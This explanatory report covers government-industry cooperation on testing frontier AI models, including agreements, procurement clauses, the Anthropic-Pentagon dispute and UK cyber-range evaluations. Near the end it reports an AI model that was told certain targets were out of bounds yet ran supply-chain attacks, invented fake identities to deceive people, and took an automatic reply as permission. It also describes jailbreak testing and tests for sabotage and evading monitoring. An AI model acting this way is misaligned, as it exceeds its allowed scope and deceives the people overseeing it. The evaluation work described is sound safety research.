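# Public-private cooperation on frontier AI: joint research institutes and secure model evaluation

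## What is public-private cooperation on frontier AI, and why do governments need it?

Public-private cooperation on frontier AI is joint work between governments and the few companies that build the most capable AI models. They test the models, study their behavior, protect them from theft and put them to public use. In the United States and the United Kingdom, where most government testing happens, nearly all of this work is voluntary.

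Two public bodies do most of the governments' share of the work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been renamed twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

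### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training at this level takes enormous computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

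Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so most frontier developers keep them secret and let customers use the model only over the internet. Some companies publish them instead. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI then assessed the model, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Because the weights were public, CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission.

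Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They are why a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The knowledge may still be in the model's weights, so an examiner can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to customers or the public. The British and American institutes jointly ran one on OpenAI's o1 model and reported on it in December 2024.

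### What each side knows

Governments test many products without much help from the manufacturer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, makes the comparison with cars, which federal researchers crash into walls with dummies inside. The researchers then publish the data and set national standards. They can do this because a car is a physical object that a laboratory can obtain. An unreleased AI model exists only on machines its developer controls, and the developer decides who may use it.

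A government could train a comparable model itself instead of asking companies for access to theirs, but this would be very expensive. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which perhaps five to ten of the world's largest companies could afford. He estimated that by 2030 the largest run might need 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions. He was extrapolating from the previous decade's trend, and he said his argument would be weaker if more computing power stopped yielding better models or if someone found a much cheaper way to train them. He also proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies. Without a project on that scale, officials who want to examine the best private models have to obtain them from the firms.

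Most of the specialists work at the same firms. In its progress reports of October 2023 and February 2024, the British institute's team listed hiring people from OpenAI and DeepMind first among its achievements.

One result is that governments have tended to learn about new frontier models late. Belfield noted that, until shortly before he wrote, they found out when the developer announced a model publicly, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. Several governments worked around this by applying extra scrutiny to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but officials can know how much was used before anyone has tested the model. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the US government instead sorts models by their abilities in cyber attack and defence, using a classified threshold. This is a better measure of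 what worries officials, but it makes them more dependent on developers, since nobody can score a model's abilities without access to it.

Developers also lack some of the knowledge they need to evaluate their models. If an engineer at an AI company asks a model how to build a weapon, she may be unable to tell whether the design it gives her would work. Many of the people who could judge the design work in weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, and the law forbids them to discuss much of what they know. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and develops methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, which have the classified knowledge.

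Governments also know more about who might steal a model. Belfield cites a security scale from RAND, a research organisation, that runs from level 1 to level 5. He judged that, as of September 2024, no AI company had reached level 3, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. He thought companies might need help from their own country's intelligence and security services to reach level 5 and hold off a capable state.

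Governments, unlike companies, can also make law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a bill already introduced that would make pre-deployment evaluation compulsory for certain models. It also reports that the Trump administration has required Anthropic, another frontier developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Both sides therefore enter voluntary cooperation knowing that the government can compel what it now requests.

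Even the developer, however, does not know everything its model can do. Belfield points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training has finished, or after the public has started using it. The company and the government therefore have to test the model to learn some of what the government wants to know, because a legal duty to disclose would not by itself produce that knowledge.

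### Four forms of cooperation

The arrangements fall into four groups.

- Testing agreements give government evaluators access to a company's models, often before release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements of this sort with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records.
- In joint research, public and private scientists work on a shared problem rather than on one product. UK AISI and Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on research in December 2025.
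- Shared secure facilities are places, or protected computer systems, where people from both sides can work on material that neither would send to the other. The American agreements of May 2026 allow for testing in classified environments. A much larger platform is under construction for another purpose: in the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes, the Department of Energy is to join its national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one system for scientific discovery.
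- Purchasing makes the government a customer, and a customer can attach conditions. America.gov, a federal website for questions about public services that opened in September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. In national security the conditions are partly public: under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, agencies must make sure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

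Google appears in three of these four examples, as a developer under test, a research partner and a supplier. Such overlap is common because there are so few frontier developers. It gives officials several ways to influence the same company and several reasons to avoid a dispute with it.

### From "safety" to "Super Intelligence"

The institutions are young, and their names have changed faster than their work.

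In November 2023, world leaders and the heads of AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, where they agreed that advanced AI carries significant risks and that testing matters. A British team that had been at work since June became the AI Safety Institute, and by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in the week of the summit, and the US AI Safety Institute was operating by the following spring.

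The first American agreements date from 2024. In April, the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff. Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The two institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

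In those years, "safety" covered both criminals using a model to build a weapon and models acting against the wishes of the people who made them. Both governments dropped the term in 2025.

The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", a word that suggests threats from hostile people and states, but it continued to work on safety in the older sense. In March 2025 its staff published their approach to misuse and to loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

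The United States made a more pointed change on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised innovators relief from such limits. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, interpreted the new name as a turn away from "safety" and towards fast development, though the body's main role stayed largely the same.

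The mission list that the Department of Commerce published with the statement supports both halves of that reading. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Two other tasks show the change of direction: assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that would burden American companies. The list omits loss of control. Testing nevertheless continued, and NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

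The Congressional Research Service also sees an apparent shift in federal policy from safety to security. Its example of a security concern is protecting AI systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks. CAISI uses "security" more broadly, to include attacks on others that a model could assist. The two meanings call for different work, since securing a model's weights doesn't prevent the model from helping a customer carry out an attack.

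In May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a forum of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that contribute to measurement standards. It is now the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the group had made so little of its work public that outsiders could hardly tell what it had been doing. Its new task groups include one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security, so it too still covers safety.

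CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, probably because of a presidential order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order's text, as given in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers websites, correspondence and reports but does not change existing regulations or contracts. The centre's new name had appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* by 12 October.

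The mission hardly changed this time. NIST's current task list for CAISSI is nearly identical to the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". MeriTalk reports that the new term legally covers the same technologies as the old one, and the Hindustan Times describes the purpose of the change as improving the public's poor opinion of AI. The new term could be misunderstood, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outdoes people at every mental task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) also points out this conflict. CAISSI's remit is existing commercial systems, however close one thinks they are to superintelligence in that sense.

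Participation has remained voluntary for developers through all these name changes. Lutnick's 2025 statement promised that innovators would be free of old limits and that their systems would remain secure by national standards. Officials depend largely on the innovators to learn whether the systems meet those standards. The problem for a government is how to get responsible behaviour from firms that know more than it does, without slowing useful work.

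## Why would a developer let a government test its models?

By May 2026, five companies had agreed to let CAISI test their models, although no federal law required them to. Each presumably expected to gain more than it lost.

### What a developer gains

A government can offer classified knowledge that no company can buy, and the industry wants more of it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. They ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security, behind a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

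Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments and could profit from the recommendations, as they disclose. Irregular's business also shows that developers will pay for expert testing. The government institutes do similar work at public expense. According to MeriTalk, CAISI credits its agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", though this is the centre's own assessment.

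Testing can also help a developer's reputation. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and they have reason to doubt the maker's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues think, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), that users, investors and insurers would have better grounds for trust if independent experts checked the company's claims. They have private auditors in mind, but a government laboratory with nothing to sell could do the same job. In July 2026, OpenAI publicly backed federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

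A record of outside tests might also help a developer in court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, and the company called the suit unfair. A developer facing such a suit would want to show that independent experts had examined its model before release. It is unclear how much weight a judge would give this evidence, unless a legislature has created a safe harbour, which legally protects companies that follow a stated procedure.

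Government business is the easiest gain to quantify. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

Finally, a company that tests voluntarily may face less pressure for stricter rules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists burdensome regulation among the harms that companies bring on themselves by releasing unsafe products. Avoiding rules can't be the whole motive, though, because in October 2026 OpenAI told California's governor that it would support compulsory shutdown controls and annual independent audits.

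### What it risks

Testing takes time, and a delayed release may hurt a developer. Askell and colleagues explain that the first company to market can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can get first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. They add that latecomers often do better, because they can build on the leader's research and know more about the market. Delay therefore hurts a developer only where being first brings a net advantage.

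A developer also has to show outsiders things it would rather keep private. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms.

The testers may also find a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, that makes officials want to restrict the model. The developer can then lose control over who uses its model and when. Anthropic was ordered to suspend a model with that capability, though a voluntary test may or may not have prompted the order.

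### Why two firms might both skip testing

A company that agrees to the test bears most of these burdens immediately, and some of the benefits, such as public trust in AI, also go to its rivals. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two firms each decide whether to let the government test a new model. A higher number means a better result.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
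| **Firm tests** | 4 for the firm, 4 for the rival | 1 for the firm, 5 for the rival |
| **Firm skips** | 5 for the firm, 1 for the rival | 2 for the firm, 2 for the rival |

If the rival tests, the firm gets 4 by testing and 5 by skipping, because it reaches the market first. If the rival skips, the firm gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better by 1 in either case. The rival has the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both tested.

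Now suppose the government gives a firm a benefit *b* for testing, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, the firm gets 4 + *b* for testing and 5 for skipping. If the rival skips, it gets 1 + *b* for testing and 2 for skipping. Testing is therefore the better choice in both cases when *b* is greater than 1. With *b* = 1.5, both firms test and each gets 5.5. The benefit only has to outweigh the advantage of skipping, which is much smaller than what the firms lose when neither tests. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping would have the same effect on their choice.

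Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described responsible AI development as a problem of this general kind. In most industries, they argue, customers, courts and regulators give companies reason to make safe products. These incentives are weaker in AI because customers know little about the risks. Products can also harm people who never bought them, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Competition then rewards companies for developing AI faster and with less care.

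They name five factors that make cooperation between companies more likely. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table:

- A larger shared gain from cooperating raises the 4.
- Less exposure for a firm that cooperates alone raises the 1.
- A smaller advantage from exploiting a careful rival lowers the 5.
- A worse outcome when nobody takes care lowers the 2.

The remaining factor is trust. With the table's current values, trust makes no difference, because a firm does better by skipping the tests even if its rival is certain to test. If skipping alone brought 3 instead of 5, each firm would do best by copying the other, so its choice would depend on what it expected the other to do.

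The same reasoning explains why a company might ask for regulation of its own industry. A rule that applies to every firm removes the advantage of taking less care. Microsoft, for example, called for rules on facial recognition that would make every company invest in reducing the risks.

The example leaves out a good deal, including that frontier developers release models repeatedly. A firm that skips a test now may find that its rival skips the next one. Suppose each firm tests until the other skips a test, then stops for good. A firm that skips first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. It does at least as well by continuing to test if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But each firm has to be able to see whether the other really tested, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms on which developers give outsiders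 access.

The example also assumes that firms care only about profit. Askell and colleagues treat this as a worst case that they don't find plausible, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. A firm that would give up more than 1 to avoid releasing a dangerous model needs no reward from the government.

Uncertainty about the contract makes testing less attractive. A firm will test if doing so is certain to win it a contract worth 3. If the chance is only one in four, the expected benefit falls to 0.75, and skipping the test is again the better choice.

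### Persuasion before punishment

The example has no regulator who can react to what a firm does. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described such a regulator in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about regulation in general. They observed that some managers comply because they think it right and others only when it pays. A regulator who always punishes will antagonise the first group, while one who only persuades will let the second exploit her.

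Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to begin with persuasion and to move up a pyramid of penalties only if the firm does not respond. A warning comes first, then civil and criminal penalties, then suspension of the firm's licence and finally its loss. When the firm begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Regulators rarely need the most severe penalties, but because these exist, firms have a reason to settle early. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check, so they proposed giving public interest groups the regulator's information and a seat in the negotiations.

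American testing of AI models has the bottom of such a pyramid but little in the middle. CAISI can ask for access, and in an extreme case the government can order a company to suspend a model, but CAISI does not issue licences or impose fines. Government purchasing could fill part of the gap, because a customer can ask for changes, stop using a product for a while, or buy from someone else.

### Purchasing as a lever

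The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US government agencies, agreed with CAISI in March 2026 to evaluate AI tools before agencies use them. CAISI would help GSA choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), interpret the scores, and try models out in real federal work, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The agreement supports USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can experiment with different models. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score the models or whether it would publish the results.

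That month GSA also circulated a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would let officials test a contractor's system at any time with their own benchmarks, and would require the contractor to provide the tools for doing so. Officials could share the results to help the contractor fix problems, but would not have to reveal the questions or methods. They could also suspend use of the system until the contractor had dealt with the faults.

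Keeping benchmarks secret helps prevent developers from training their models to do well on the test questions, but it also makes a bad result hard to dispute. The tests were to cover "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety, bias and truthfulness, so contractors would have had to trust officials to apply a vague standard fairly.

The draft went well beyond testing. It licensed the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the developer's own policies, although it did not require the developer to retrain the model.

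GSA revised the clause twice after industry criticism. It pulled back from the broad licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The current version, issued on 28 September, took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes changes that reduce the contractor's risk, such as a limit on what it owes if it loses the contract for cause. GSA also removed most of the draft's language on "unbiased AI principles".

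The automated tests remain, however, and officials may now suspend use of a model "at any time". The June wording let them suspend it only until the contractor had fixed performance problems. That was closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, because a company would know how to end the penalty. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the drafts still fear that officials could use the tests for ideological content to exclude firms.

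The clause is a weaker incentive for pre-deployment evaluation than it looks, because officials test the system as their own staff use it. They can learn whether it is accurate in an office, but they learn little about whether a criminal could use the public version to build a weapon. The March draft did not require a contractor to let CAISI examine its unreleased models, so a developer could meet the clause's terms without pre-deployment evaluation. Brundage and colleagues recommend a more relevant requirement. They would write independent audits of frontier developers into purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence.

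### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the government used its power as a buyer far more harshly, in a dispute with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use the company's model, Claude. The dispute was not about whether Anthropic would let its models be tested.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on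 the later court opinion.

President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, officials also feared that a defence system built on Claude might fail when they needed it. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and government users had run into those refusals. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

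Anthropic said current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and it worried about how AI surveillance affects civil liberties, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. In court, Anthropic argued that the government had retaliated against it for saying so publicly.

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on four of its five claims. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* gives some of her reasons. Days before he called Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its technology. The government had also kept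 discussing possible work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model. She did not think either action showed that officials really feared sabotage.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough support for its security concern and had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She objected that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, whereas Congress had wanted to stop things like sabotage by foreign adversaries.

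Anthropic therefore remains shut out of Pentagon work, although the California ruling blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

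### Does the power to exclude a firm help?

Anthropic had been sharing models with government testers since 2024, but this did not protect it in the contract dispute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI still signed their testing agreements in May 2026, two months after the designation. CAISI reported at the same time that it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. Anthropic still wants government customers. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector. Companies may be cooperating because they find it useful or because they fear being excluded next, and we can't tell which from the agreements alone.

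Whether testing is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a company can lose. Suppose, in the two-firm example, that a firm that tests also gets government business worth 3, with a one-in-four chance that officials later drop the firm. If it would lose only that business, the expected benefit is 2.25, and testing is still worthwhile. If a quarrel with officials would also drive away private customers and leave the firm 10 worse off than if it had never dealt with the government, the expected benefit falls to −0.25, and the firm would do better to stay away. Judge Lin drew a similar line. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but legal trouble starts when the government punishes the supplier outside the deal.

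This argument holds only if a firm that refuses testing is safe from government punishment. Hegseth's proposal to use the Defense Production Act suggests that it may not be, and a firm that can be punished either way has less reason to refuse.

It also helps if companies know what will get them excluded, which at present is hard for them to know. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Its terms or enforcement may differ from Anthropic's in some way that mattered to officials, but another developer would struggle to tell from outside.

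Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The same caution could affect testing, because evaluators depend on developers to tell them where a model misbehaves. The government's power to exclude a firm probably makes developers more willing to sign testing agreements, but less willing to volunteer bad news to a customer who could use it against them.

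## How does a government test a model before release?

In November 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release. OpenAI supplied an early version without the safeguards against cyber attack that the public version has. Between 10 and 13 November, the model tried 12 times to break into a simulated company network and succeeded every time. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published its results on 1 December, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

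TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the Prime Minister received the findings before the public did. Customers had the model for about two weeks before they could read the government's findings. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards. News accounts of the test don't mention any change OpenAI made because of it.

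Most tests follow roughly this order. The government and the developer agree on access, the government's evaluators choose which dangers to look for, and the developer supplies a version of the model, often with reduced safeguards. The evaluators run the model repeatedly and compare its performance with that of human experts. They tell the developer what they found, the developer may fix some of the problems, and the evaluators may publish their results.

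### The agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements, which provided for both access to new models and joint research on evaluation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a kind of document that Jackson (2024) calls non-binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

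Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, after CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements. Besides testing before release, NIST's announcement lists these terms:

- CAISI can assess models after release and do related research with the developer.
- The two sides share information, so that developers can improve their products voluntarily and officials can see how American AI compares with foreign AI.
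- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.

The agreements' provision for classified testing matters because a good test question can itself be secret. An official testing whether a model understands some secret detail of weapon design cannot send that detail to a company's ordinary servers.

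CAISI's total of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret. It includes evaluations from both before and after release, and the announcement doesn't list the models, the results or the number of tests that led to a change.

The public description also doesn't specify how many days before release a developer must hand over a model, whether the developer may exclude a subject from testing, who decides on publication, or what happens if CAISI finds something alarming the day before a launch. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments in general usually depend on individually negotiated contracts for access, and that developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. In August the White House announced that it had finalised another voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting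 date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

British access to models looks much the same. UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and it announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI announced its own. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) uses the phrase "voluntary agreements" for both institutes. Some clauses, such as those on secrecy, may well be binding. But a developer that stopped sending models to either institute would probably not be breaking any law, so access in both countries depends mainly on goodwill.

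That goodwill has extended to repeat testing. After UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026, it received a newer version of the model to test.

### Choosing the risks and removing the safeguards

UK AISI tests for more than the cyber, biological and chemical risks that CAISI concentrates on. In 2026 it also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, whether they disclose that they are AI when asked, and whether AI companies' internal monitoring systems would catch a misbehaving model.

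Most of the detailed results are about cyber attacks, probably because they are the easiest danger to test realistically. Evaluators can build a fake network, let the model attack it, and see whether it gets in. They can't let a model try to make a pathogen, so in biology they rely more on questions, partial tasks and expert judgement.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI tests for cyber misuse under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. These tests therefore measure what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or got past its protections, which is much more than it would do for an ordinary customer.

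Evaluators separately test how hard it is to get past those protections. They look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many different requests. By December 2025, the time UK AISI's team needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The team could still bypass some protection in every system it tested.

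### Comparing the model with human experts

A success rate means little unless one knows how hard the task is. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's basic cyber suite has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The institute assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in the set it uses for this measure and asked experts to estimate the rest. It warns that these estimates may be too high or too low.

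The institute uses these times to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The test limited the model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November.

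Then the suite became too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a token limit. The institute could tell that the model had beaten the previous trend, but not by how much.

### Attacks on simulated networks

For harder tests, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The network is small and weakly protected, nobody is defending it, and the model starts with access to it.

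In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment.

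The institute said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. To find out more, it spent five months building Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra later attacked. This network has automatic defences, separate areas for office work, administration and research, and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, Diario TI reports. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

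GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

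A setup error made the test easier than the institute had planned by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The institute had also turned off one of Windows' security features, which did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching. The result therefore shows that the models can take over a fairly well-protected network from a foothold inside it, but not that they can get that foothold or avoid a competent defender.

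Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a private test, in which the model attacked current, commercially available software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any at the top level. A model that succeeds against a simulated company can evidently still fail against real products.

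### Would the model do it unasked?

Range tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of what GPT-6 Astra would do against its instructions. The institute gave the model a security task in a simulation and put certain targets out of bounds. It counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on.

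GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still attacked occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

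The model often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking first was therefore not simply an improvement in behaviour.

OpenAI's safety overview says that, across its own evaluations, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is compatible with the institute's finding, because a model can behave better in most situations and worse in one. The institute also ran the model without the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. Even so, anyone who relied only on OpenAI's overall comparison would have missed an important exception, which is a good reason to have a second tester.

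### How much can ten runs settle?

Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 within weeks, but with so few runs, chance could easily have produced the difference.

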